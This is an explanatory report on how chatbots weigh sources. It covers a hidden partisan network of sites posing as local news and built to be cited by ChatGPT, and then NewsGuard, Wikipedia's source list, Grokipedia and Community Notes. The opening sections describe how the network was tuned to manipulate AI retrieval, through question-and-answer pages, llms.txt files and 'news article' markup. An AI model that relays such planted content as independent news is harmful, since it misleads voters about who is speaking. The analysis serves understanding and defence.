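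Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. She thinks the operator should have disclosed the funding, or at least the link between the sites. Most of the 37 sites make their politics obvious to readers and link to sources such as congressional voting records. This partly defends the sites, but it doesn't justify a chatbot repeating their claims without mentioning their politics.

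A site can also target chatbots without posing as a newspaper. The Ballot Brief is a reference site about the election that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* test in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first used established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in the newspaper's second round of tests it also often linked to the Ballot Brief. An audit of election answers can therefore go out of date before the election is over.

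### Why the sites got through

Every Senate race has some national coverage, so a model that searches for one will find pages from established outlets, but small races attract little reporting. NPR also asked about five candidates for Michigan city councils whom the Wolverine State Report, a site in the network, had covered. ChatGPT cited that site all five times. The lack of reporting on small races creates data voids like those that helped the Pravda network. Paywalls and blocks on AI companies can also keep a good newspaper's coverage of such a race out of the answer.

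The operator also wrote pages that search systems are likely to rank highly. These systems look for pages whose wording and meaning are close to the query, and many of the network's articles consist of a question a voter might ask, followed by the answer. A news report on a council meeting, by contrast, might not mention a candidate's views on housing costs until its ninth paragraph. The sites also explicitly allow many AI companies' programs to read them, and each has a file called llms.txt, which lists its articles in plain text for language models. Alisha Ukani of the University of Washington told NPR that most websites don't have one. The Beacon's file contained enough information for a model to tell that every article was about the same man.

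The Beacon also presents itself as local news through its name and labels. Its source code, which software reads but visitors normally don't see, marks its pages as "news articles" and describes the site as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. The operator wrote those labels, and nothing on the page proves them. Experiments with invented newspapers and unfamiliar account names had already suggested that impersonators could exploit models in this way. Impersonators have reason to imitate local news because most Democrats and most Republicans trust it.

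Finally, the pages may have contained nothing false, and McCann may well have had a detailed plan. But ChatGPT was comparing candidates, and the Beacon covered only one of them. The chatbots had done well in August when NPR tested them on foreign propaganda, but those questions rested on false stories that a model could refute. Even then, the chatbots cited state-controlled media about as often as search engines listed it, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

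A small calculation shows how this can mislead a model. Suppose it is as likely as not that McCann's opponent has published a detailed plan too. A real local newspaper would report such a plan 80% of the time, and would report nothing if there were no plan. If the newspaper has reported nothing, the odds that a plan exists are:

1 × 0.2/1 = 1/5

That is a probability of about 17%. The Beacon would report nothing whether or not the opponent had a plan, so its silence multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A model that mistook the Beacon for a newspaper would wrongly conclude that the opponent probably had no plan, even if every sentence on the site were true. A reliability prior doesn't prevent this error, because it only concerns the claims a source makes.

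Institutional trust and user-relative trust both depend on knowing who is behind a page. Under institutional trust, a model should give a Kalamazoo newspaper considerable weight and a disguised advertisement very little. Under user-relative trust, a Democrat might be glad to read a Democratic group's case for McCann, and a Republican might discount it. Neither can weigh the case this way if the answer attributes it to the Kalamazoo Beacon without saying who is behind the site.

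### How the companies responded

In NPR's test, Gemini cited none of the network's sites, though it declined to answer seven of the 37 questions. The sites also didn't appear on the first page of Google's search results or in its AI Overviews. Google's spokesperson said the company builds its AI features on search ranking systems that block spam. Those systems did not catch every site immediately. In early October, VisionHeight had found one on the first page of Google's results, above Ballotpedia, a long-established encyclopedia of American politics. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action".

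Gemini had a clean record here, but in NewsGuard's test it cited lookalike sites in 10 of its 24 answers. This is possibly because 37 sites registered in a few minutes look like spam, while a site from an established political publisher, with regular articles and some real news, doesn't. If so, Google's filter is good at catching mass-produced sites but not at recognising political ownership.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated claims from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

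In an earlier NewsGuard audit, chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian imitations. None of the ten companies in that audit replied to NewsGuard's request for comment, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements", and that the company acts to improve answers when someone reports a problem. Judging the Kalamazoo Beacon would be hard for a voter, since a reporter and a security firm had failed to discover who ran it. After the reply, NPR ran one of its queries five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, though only some of the answers still described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

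## NewsGuard and Wikipedia's list of source ratings

NPR couldn't find out who ran the Kalamazoo Beacon, but a reviewer could still have warned voters that the site hid its owner and covered only one candidate. NewsGuard pays journalists to review websites in this way and sells the results. Wikipedia's volunteer editors also rate sources, to decide which ones its articles may cite. Both publish their standards, so people who disagree with a rating can see the standards behind it.

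### How NewsGuard scores a site

Two journalists, Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, founded NewsGuard in 2018. The company has rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Reviewers apply nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none. The weights below come from NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026.

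The last column shows the scores for an imaginary site that a political group set up two months ago under the name of a local newspaper. Everything it publishes is true, and it carries no advertising. But it covers only one candidate, presents praise as news, and doesn't name its owner, editor or writers.

| Criterion | Points | Imaginary site |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or egregiously misleading content | 22 | 22 |
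| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | 0 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | 0 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 0 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | 0 |
| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 | 0 |
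| Total | 100 | 52 |

The site passes the corrections criterion because it is less than a year old and has published nothing that needs correcting. Its score of 52 falls in NewsGuard's 40 to 59 band, which is labeled "Proceed with Caution" and described as unreliable. The criteria therefore flag a site that misleads readers only by omission, which a reliability prior would miss.

The total can also mislead. A site that regularly publishes falsehoods loses 22 points, and probably another 18, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason to fail the second. If the site passed everything else, it would score 60, which counts as "Credible with Exceptions", eight points above the imaginary site. In practice it would probably also fail the corrections criterion. Still, a developer using NewsGuard's data would learn more from the nine separate results than from the total.

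Pass-or-fail scoring also lets a single judgement change a site's score substantially. In 2024 NewsGuard decided that *The New York Times* did not separate news from opinion clearly enough, and the newspaper's score fell from 100 to 87.5. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but says partial credit isn't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. It also acknowledges that professional outlets in dangerous places lose five points for withholding reporters' names to protect them.

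A NewsGuard analyst drafts each rating, and at least one senior editor and both chief executives review it. If a site seems likely to fail a criterion, the analyst asks the publisher for comment and includes any relevant reply in the published explanation. A publisher can also send a longer complaint, which NewsGuard posts on its website. The company says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its reviewers. But the process includes no outside body that can overrule NewsGuard, so a publisher that disputes its rating has to persuade NewsGuard itself.

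### Who uses the ratings

NewsGuard's customers include individual subscribers and advertisers. Advertisers buy most online ads through software. An average campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser could check, so some use the ratings to keep their ads off sites that publish false stories. NewsGuard says leading AI companies and search engines also use its data.

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced a browser extension upgrade that shows its ratings in ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google did not add this feature. If ChatGPT cites TASS, the Russian state news agency, a subscriber sees a score of 15 out of 100. The score appears only after the model has chosen its sources, so it can change what the subscriber believes without affecting ChatGPT's answer.

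NewsGuard's own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, uses the ratings earlier, to limit which sources it can draw on. The company launched the chatbot in June and says it answers only from 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted, and pays the publishers it cites (NewsGuard, 2026). This is a strict form of institutional trust, although each user chooses whether to adopt it.

### Newsmax and the Federal Trade Commission

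Newsmax, a conservative cable channel and website, had a NewsGuard score of 20 in December 2024. It had been accusing NewsGuard of bias against conservative media since 2022. Its allies among Republican officials included Andrew Ferguson, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American antitrust and consumer protection law. In November 2024, Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made him the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

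That May, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It had 31 parts and covered the company's ratings, methods, finances, customers and correspondence since 2018. NewsGuard handed over about 41,000 pages but objected to naming its customers, fearing that the FTC would pressure them too.

The FTC was also reviewing a merger between two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic (IPG). In June 2025 it proposed to allow the merger if the new company stopped directing advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints, except when an individual advertiser expressly asked for this. Newsmax complained that this draft still let Omnicom use NewsGuard, which Newsmax considered biased and left-wing. NewsGuard agrees that the draft would not have affected it, but says this is because it rates journalistic practice, not politics.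 In September the FTC widened its definition of a political or ideological viewpoint to include judgements about whether news reports are true and whether an outlet meets professional standards of journalism.

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on 6 February 2026, with lawyers from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. It argued that the demand and the merger order were retaliation for its ratings and violated the First Amendment. In March, Ferguson rejected the company's separate request to the FTC to cancel the demand. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, he wrote that 16 other recipients had demands outstanding in the same investigation and that NewsGuard had not said it had changed its ratings in response.

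In April the FTC settled with three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, on terms it called materially identical to Omnicom's. It then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had made them unnecessary. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard still wanted an injunction because the settlement extended the restrictions to more of its potential customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that winning the case later could not undo.

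NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the investigation had restricted its speech by imposing a financial burden, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). It had told the trial court that its legal costs were approaching 30% of its revenue from advertising services, and that a long-standing client had declined to renew after the Omnicom order. At a later oral argument in the D.C. Circuit, the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. A court that found too little harm could leave undecided whether the orders are constitutional.

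### The conservative complaint and the free-speech defence

The strongest conservative argument against NewsGuard concerns the advertising market. According to the FTC, the five largest agencies agreed through their trade associations to use common "brand safety" standards from 2018, and a website that fell below the standard for "misinformation" risked losing its advertising from all five. If so, a low-rated publisher could not turn to an agency with different standards, and a private opinion about its journalism could have the effect of a rule. This argument applies even if NewsGuard's ratings are accurate, because competing agencies might still be expected to offer advertisers different standards.

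The agencies settled, so the FTC did not have to prove its account at trial. NewsGuard also says it has less than 0.1% of the market for advertisers' brand-safety tools. If that figure is right, NewsGuard's own ratings can't have directed much of the money, though the agencies may have relied on other lists.

The evidence of political bias is weaker. The conservative Media Research Center contends, in studies described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher. NewsGuard replies that Fox News has scored above MSNBC and the conservative Daily Caller above the liberal Daily Kos. Neither point settles the question, because a gap in average scores could reflect differences in the quality of the journalism, and NewsGuard chose pairs that suited its case. A study publicised by the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, found that right-leaning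 American sources scored lower but did not attribute this to political bias. One of the researchers explained that small, very partisan sites often lack the editorial practices that NewsGuard looks for.

Conservatives can still object to the choice of criteria. A new site with two writers may report accurately without a corrections page or a staff list, and several criteria rest explicitly on "NewsGuard's judgment". Left-wing publishers have objected too. Consortium News, which had a low rating, sued NewsGuard in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected opinion.

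The free-speech defence would hold even if NewsGuard were biased. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, objected to the merger order by quoting the Supreme Court's statement that government may not "un-bias" private expression. On this view, Newsmax is free to criticise the ratings and advertisers are free to ignore them, but officials may not penalise NewsGuard for publishing them. NewsGuard's lawyers also cite an April 2025 interview about online censorship, in which Ferguson said that regulators can investigate a company and cost it a lot of money, so that "the path of least resistance is: 'Do what we say'". In August 2025 another judge in the same court blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because it likely violated the First Amendment, and the FTC has appealed.

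Ferguson answers that the merger made it easier for agencies to collude. He says the FTC changed the order because Newsmax, the British channel GB News and two conservative groups warned that the first version might not prevent collusion. The order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to every similar service.

The weak point in the FTC's case is the wording of its orders. The FTC could have stopped collusion by barring the agencies from agreeing on any common standard, but its orders also restrict what each agency may do alone. An agency can't steer advertising away from a site for poor journalistic standards unless the advertiser asks. The orders also define a judgement about accuracy as a political viewpoint, so hardly any rating of news sources could count as neutral, however careful its method. The orders bind advertising agencies, not AI companies, for which the FTC has made a separate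 proposal on accuracy.

### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

Wikipedia's editors used to argue repeatedly about the same outlets, so they began summarising past decisions on a page called the perennial sources list. Chatbots learn from Wikipedia and often cite it, so the editors' decisions can affect a model's answer even if its developer never looks at the list.

Wikipedia's editors rate sources through discussion rather than points. Under Wikipedia's policy, they judge a source by its reputation for fact-checking and accuracy, and a biased source can still be reliable. Anyone can start a discussion on a public noticeboard. For an important decision, editors hold a request for comment, which typically runs for about a month and often offers four options, from "generally reliable" to "deprecated". An editor who took no part then writes up the outcome, giving more weight to arguments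 based on policy than to the number of votes. Editors normally add a source to the list after one such request or two substantial discussions.

| Rating | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Can normally cite the source on subjects it knows |
| No consensus | Has to judge case by case |
| Generally unreliable | Should normally find something better |
| Deprecated | Should almost never cite the source, and may see a warning on trying to |
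| Blacklisted | Cannot save a new link to the site without special permission |

Wikipedia editors can still cite a deprecated outlet for uncontroversial facts about itself, such as who its editor is. A source can also have different ratings for different subjects on Wikipedia's list, which NewsGuard's single score does not allow.

Any Wikipedia editor can propose a new request for comment on a source's rating, though others will expect new evidence or a change in the source. In February 2017, editors decided that use of the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* should be "generally prohibited", citing a reputation for poor fact-checking, sensationalism and fabrication. The newspaper called the decision a politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press and pointed out that only 75 editors had taken part, of whom 53 supported the ban. Editors reopened the question and confirmed the decision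 in 2019. The list now notes that some editors consider the newspaper's older articles more reliable.

NewsGuard reached the opposite result in the same year. It had rated MailOnline, the newspaper's website, as unreliable, but after MailOnline objected, NewsGuard admitted that it had been wrong on some points and withdrew the verdict. NewsGuard's process gives publishers a direct way to correct mistakes, but it also lets large publishers apply pressure. On Wikipedia, publishers have no special right of reply, and their case depends on what volunteers are willing to argue, but readers can see the whole debate.

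### Objections from Larry Sanger and Congress

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia in 2001 and left the next year, called for an end to "source blacklists" in his 2025 *Nine Theses on Wikipedia*. He argues that an article can't describe a dispute neutrally if editors exclude the outlets where one side makes its case. Wikipedia's list has many examples of what he objects to. Editors have deprecated Newsmax, the Daily Caller and *The Epoch Times*, and they rate Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science, while they rate CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable.

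Republican Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in an October 2025 letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers. He objected that editors had blacklisted the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, but considered the Southern Poverty Law Center, a liberal civil rights group, reliable. In August, House Republicans James Comer and Nancy Mace had opened an inquiry into organised attempts to manipulate articles, mainly about Israel. They asked Wikimedia for information that could identify some editors.

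The foundation says that volunteers write the content rules and that it does not decide which sources they use. Wales defends giving established and peer-reviewed sources more weight than fringe ones. Supporters of the list say editors have also deprecated left-wing sites, including Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone. The Heritage Foundation is a special case because editors acted after reports that it planned to identify anonymous Wikipedia contributors.

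The critics have some systematic evidence. Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza analysed nearly 30 million citations in the English Wikipedia and found a moderate lean towards liberal news outlets, which remained after they accounted for ratings of the outlets' factual reliability. The list is only one influence on what editors cite, since they may simply prefer the newspapers they read. But it is hard to attribute the lean entirely to liberal outlets being more accurate, unless the ratings overstate the reliability of conservative ones.

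If editors abolished the list, as Sanger proposes, they would still have to decide which sources to believe in each article, and would repeat the same arguments thousands of times. He also proposes that Wikipedia publish competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view. That would be closer to user-relative trust, because readers could choose the version whose sources they accept.

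### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025, after Musk repeatedly accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides whether to accept corrections that users suggest, so readers cannot follow a debate among editors about whether a source is good enough.

Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech compared nearly all of Grokipedia with Wikipedia soon after the launch. They found that much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, but that it cited far more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted. Its citations included dozens to Infowars, a conspiracy site, and Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum.

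Wikipedia's list is an unfair test of Grokipedia, which was founded to reject Wikipedia's judgement. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore also used academic researchers' ratings of websites, and Grokipedia again cited more low-quality sources than Wikipedia. But Grokipedia started with nearly 900,000 articles, so dozens of citations to extremist sites are few, and some may have documented what a site said about itself.

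Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri compared more than 17,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles with Grokipedia's versions. Grokipedia's were much longer but had fewer references per word. Where the two encyclopedias differed most, Grokipedia's news sources were further to the right, mainly in articles on politics, history and religion. Musk's supporters could call this a correction of the lean that Yang and Colavizza found. The comparison didn't check whether the articles were true, so it can't show which encyclopedia is closer to the facts. In a comparison of 72 pairs of articles, Aliakbar Mehdizadeh and Martin Hilbert found that Grokipedia relied less on academic work and more on user-generated content and advocacy groups, which is harder to defend as political balance.

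Other companies' chatbots have started to use Grokipedia. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited it in several answers. Because Grok adapted many Grokipedia articles from Wikipedia, a model that reads both may count one account as two independent sources.

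## Fact-checkers and Community Notes

NewsGuard and Wikipedia's editors rate whole outlets, but a careful newspaper sometimes publishes a false story and a partisan blog is sometimes right. Fact-checkers judge one claim at a time. Until 2025, Meta paid professional fact-checkers to do this for posts in the United States on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It then gave the job to its users, copying Community Notes from X, formerly Twitter. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, a method called bridging. Like institutional trust, bridging gives every user the same answer, but the public sets the standard instead of established institutions.

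### Meta's fact-checking programme

Meta started its fact-checking programme in December 2016, after critics blamed false stories on Facebook for influencing that year's presidential election. It eventually worked with about 90 organisations around the world, including the American site PolitiFact. As PolitiFact describes the process, Meta collected posts that might be false, and the fact-checkers chose which claims to examine by their own editorial standards. They did original reporting, using primary sources, interviews and public data, then rated the claim. If they found a post false or misleading, Meta labelled it, showed it to fewer people, and notified users who had shared it. Meta exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking.

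Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with about 14,000 participants and found that labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 13% and 17%. If a model applied user-relative trust by leaving out fact-checkers whenever a user distrusted them, it would withhold evidence that persuades some of those users.

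Many Americans distrust fact-checkers. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers are biased.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025. He said in a video that it had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*, 2025). Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency, had threatened Zuckerberg in the past. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump guessed, "Probably" (OPB, *Meta says it will end fact checking*, 2025).

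The complaint about censorship applies more to Meta than to the fact-checkers, who rated claims but did not decide how many people would see a post. Meta could have kept the labels without reducing the posts' reach. The complaint about bias is harder to assess. OPB points out that researchers lacked the data to prove or disprove bias across a whole platform. It also notes that Republicans had circulated more unfounded claims, so unequal results would not prove bias, just as they did not in the case of Twitter's suspensions.

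According to Meta's *Community Notes*, last updated in September 2026, the notes that replaced fact-checks in the United States do not affect how widely a post can spread, and politicians' posts can receive them. Meta still uses fact-checkers in other countries, but it has begun testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and will drop fact-checkers there if it is satisfied with the results.

Early evidence suggests that Community Notes has poor coverage. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that notes covered just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis looked at the midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the change, and found that volunteers corrected politicians, whom the old programme had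 left alone, but that some of their notes were not really fact-checks.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Twitter's researchers described the algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the original name of Community Notes. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a simple majority decided, the larger political camp could put notes on whatever it disliked. The algorithm instead tries to predict every rating as a sum of four parts:

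predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general average of all ratings.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is high for someone who rates most notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, the score that decides whether X shows it.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

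The Community Notes algorithm finds the axis that best explains which raters agree with each other, without labels for who is on the left or the right. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that this axis closely matches political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning raters and positive values for right-leaning raters.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, to make the following total as small as possible:

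sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + sum of i_u² + sum of i_n²) + 0.03 × (sum of f_u² + sum of f_n²)

The first term measures how wrong the predictions are. The other two penalize large values. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on positions, so the algorithm attributes a note's good ratings to shared politics where it can, and only what politics leaves unexplained counts towards the note's helpfulness. The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker explain that it stays the same size however many ratings a note has, so a few good ratings may not be enough to overcome it.

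According to X's documentation, a note normally needs a helpfulness score of 0.40 to be shown. The live system runs several versions of this model and adds further checks.

Suppose two notes each have ten ratings. The general average is 0.3, all the raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and their earlier ratings place each rater at −1 or +1 on the axis.

| | Rated helpful by raters at −1 | Rated helpful by raters at +1 | Share of helpful ratings | Helpfulness score | Shown |
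|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.50 | Yes |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.20 | No |

Both sides give note A an average of 0.8, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The two sides disagree completely about note B, and its numbers have to satisfy two equations:

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 (raters at −1)

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0 (raters at +1)

Adding them gives 0.6 + 2 × i_n = 1, so the note's helpfulness is 0.2 and its position is −0.5. These figures leave out the penalty, which would only change the two scores to 0.49 and 0.20.

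The helpfulness score estimates how someone midway between the two camps would rate the note. It gives both camps the same weight, even when eight of the ten raters come from one of them. A note can pass even if one camp likes it more than the other does. With the same starting values, a note that everyone in one camp and half of the other found helpful would score 0.45 and pass.

### Effects on sharing

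People share a post much less once a note appears on it. Two research groups estimated the effect by comparing posts that received a note with similar posts that did not. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, compared each noted post with an average of posts without notes that had the same early history. Chuai and colleagues matched each noted post with one similar post and compared how sharing changed after the note.

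| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Fall in reposts after the note appeared | 45.7% | 61.2% |
| Fall in the post's total reposts | 11.4% | 14.9% |

The second figure is so much smaller than the first because most sharing happens before the note arrives. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but the average post that received a note got half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. They estimated that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%. Notes also had less effect on political posts and posts from influential accounts, where a correction might matter most.

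X has tried to reach people who saw a post before its note appeared. In July 2026 Elon Musk said that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Meta already notifies some people who reposted or commented on such a post.

These estimates cover only posts that received a note, and most proposed notes never appear. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* puts the share visible on X at 10.9%. Some notes stay hidden because the camps disagree, and others because too few people have rated them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict have fewer.

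The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on the contested subject of COVID-19 vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the vaccine notes they examined were entirely accurate. Notes also have an advantage over a bare label because they explain what is wrong. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that users trusted notes more than generic misinformation flags. Whether the author is a volunteer or a professional may matter less. In *Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, fact-checks attributed to a crowd reduced confidence in false claims as much as those attributed to experts.

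### Whether Republicans' posts receive more notes

Republicans were still flagged more often than Democrats when both sides had to agree, which is evidence that biased fact-checkers weren't the reason platforms sanctioned Republicans more often. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) studied 218,382 English-language Community Notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

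| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that were rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Share of notes rated helpful | 70% | 30% |

X therefore flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the flagged posts. Democrats still outnumbered Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts, so the gap did not arise simply because Republicans posted more. The Republican share had, however, grown considerably since Musk bought the platform.

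The increase in the Republican share from 60% to 70% is the most informative result. If left-leaning volunteers had been writing unfair notes about Republicans, right-leaning raters should have rejected more of those notes, and the share should have fallen. The increase is good evidence that the gap doesn't come from the note writers' politics, and it undermines the main argument Musk and Zuckerberg gave for replacing fact-checkers.

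It doesn't show how often an ordinary Republican or Democrat posts something false. Volunteers write notes about posts they see, so a few prolific accounts with large audiences could produce much of the gap. The right-leaning people who volunteer to rate notes may also be less sceptical of established sources than other Republicans are.

### What notes cite

Community Notes still relies on people to decide which sources to trust, since notes usually link to a source and raters judge whether it is good. Uku Kangur and colleagues found that most sources cited in notes were left-leaning news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy, and that raters favored notes with more factual sources. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that citing politically unbiased sources also improved notes' ratings.

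More recently, Li and Bakker examined 1,332 human-written notes from November 2025 to January 2026. Posts on X were by far the most common source, cited in 18.7% of the notes, compared with 7.6% for Wikipedia and 1.6% for Reuters. Only 42% of the links led to a site in Lin and colleagues' composite of expert ratings, largely because so many went to social media. The links that did averaged 0.75, well above the composite's 0.53 for Fox News. These results suggest that when volunteers cite news outlets, they mostly choose ones that experts also rate highly. But an X post can contain anything from an official video to a rumour, so much of the evidence in notes has no source rating.

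Notes also depend partly on the professional fact-checkers they were supposed to replace. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a fact-checking organisation, rising to 7% of those rated helpful. Notes on posts connected to a wider false narrative were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers. These figures probably understate the dependence, since a volunteer can read a fact-check and then link to the original document it used. If fact-checkers lose Meta's money and publish less, volunteers will have less to cite. Meta's own system could suffer, because it requires every note to include a link.

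### AI note writers

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 one of them, the Community Writer, was writing most of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at Musk's company SpaceXAI, built it on Grok. The system receives posts that users have questioned and predicts which ones could get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and draft notes, and other models reject the weak drafts. After submitting a note, the system monitors the ratings and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail.

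In that month the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a human, and 30% had none proposed by an AI. X reports that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since it admitted AI writers. Human volunteers still do all the rating. But X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system (DiResta, 2026, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*), so one company owns the platform, the language model and the largest supplier of corrections.

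Whether AI notes are better than human ones depends on the comparison.

| Measured by | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and humans on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

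The first two rows come from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* and De, Slaughter and colleagues' *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). AI writers did better in both, but they can choose posts on which a note is likely to succeed. They also have to choose such posts, because X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit if too few succeed.

Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, and their AI writer did worse. This was not a fair test of writing either. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, against 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against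 0.18). That is the best evidence of the three that AI can write notes at least as well as volunteers.

The AI writer also relied more on established sources. It cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, the BBC in 4.2%, and the fact-checking site Snopes in 3.9%, each several times the human rate. Raters were more likely to say that its notes had good sources, but also that they were unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. Neutral and left-leaning volunteers rated its notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes, while right-leaning volunteers rated them only about 1 point higher. The study did not test whether the sources caused this difference, but we would expect such a gap if some raters trust Reuters and the BBC more than others do.

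Combining human and AI work has gone less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and revises using volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the revisions made notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the main claim. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status. They had a median of five raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and most people who rated the first version did not rate the second.

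### Could bridging set a model's trust in sources?

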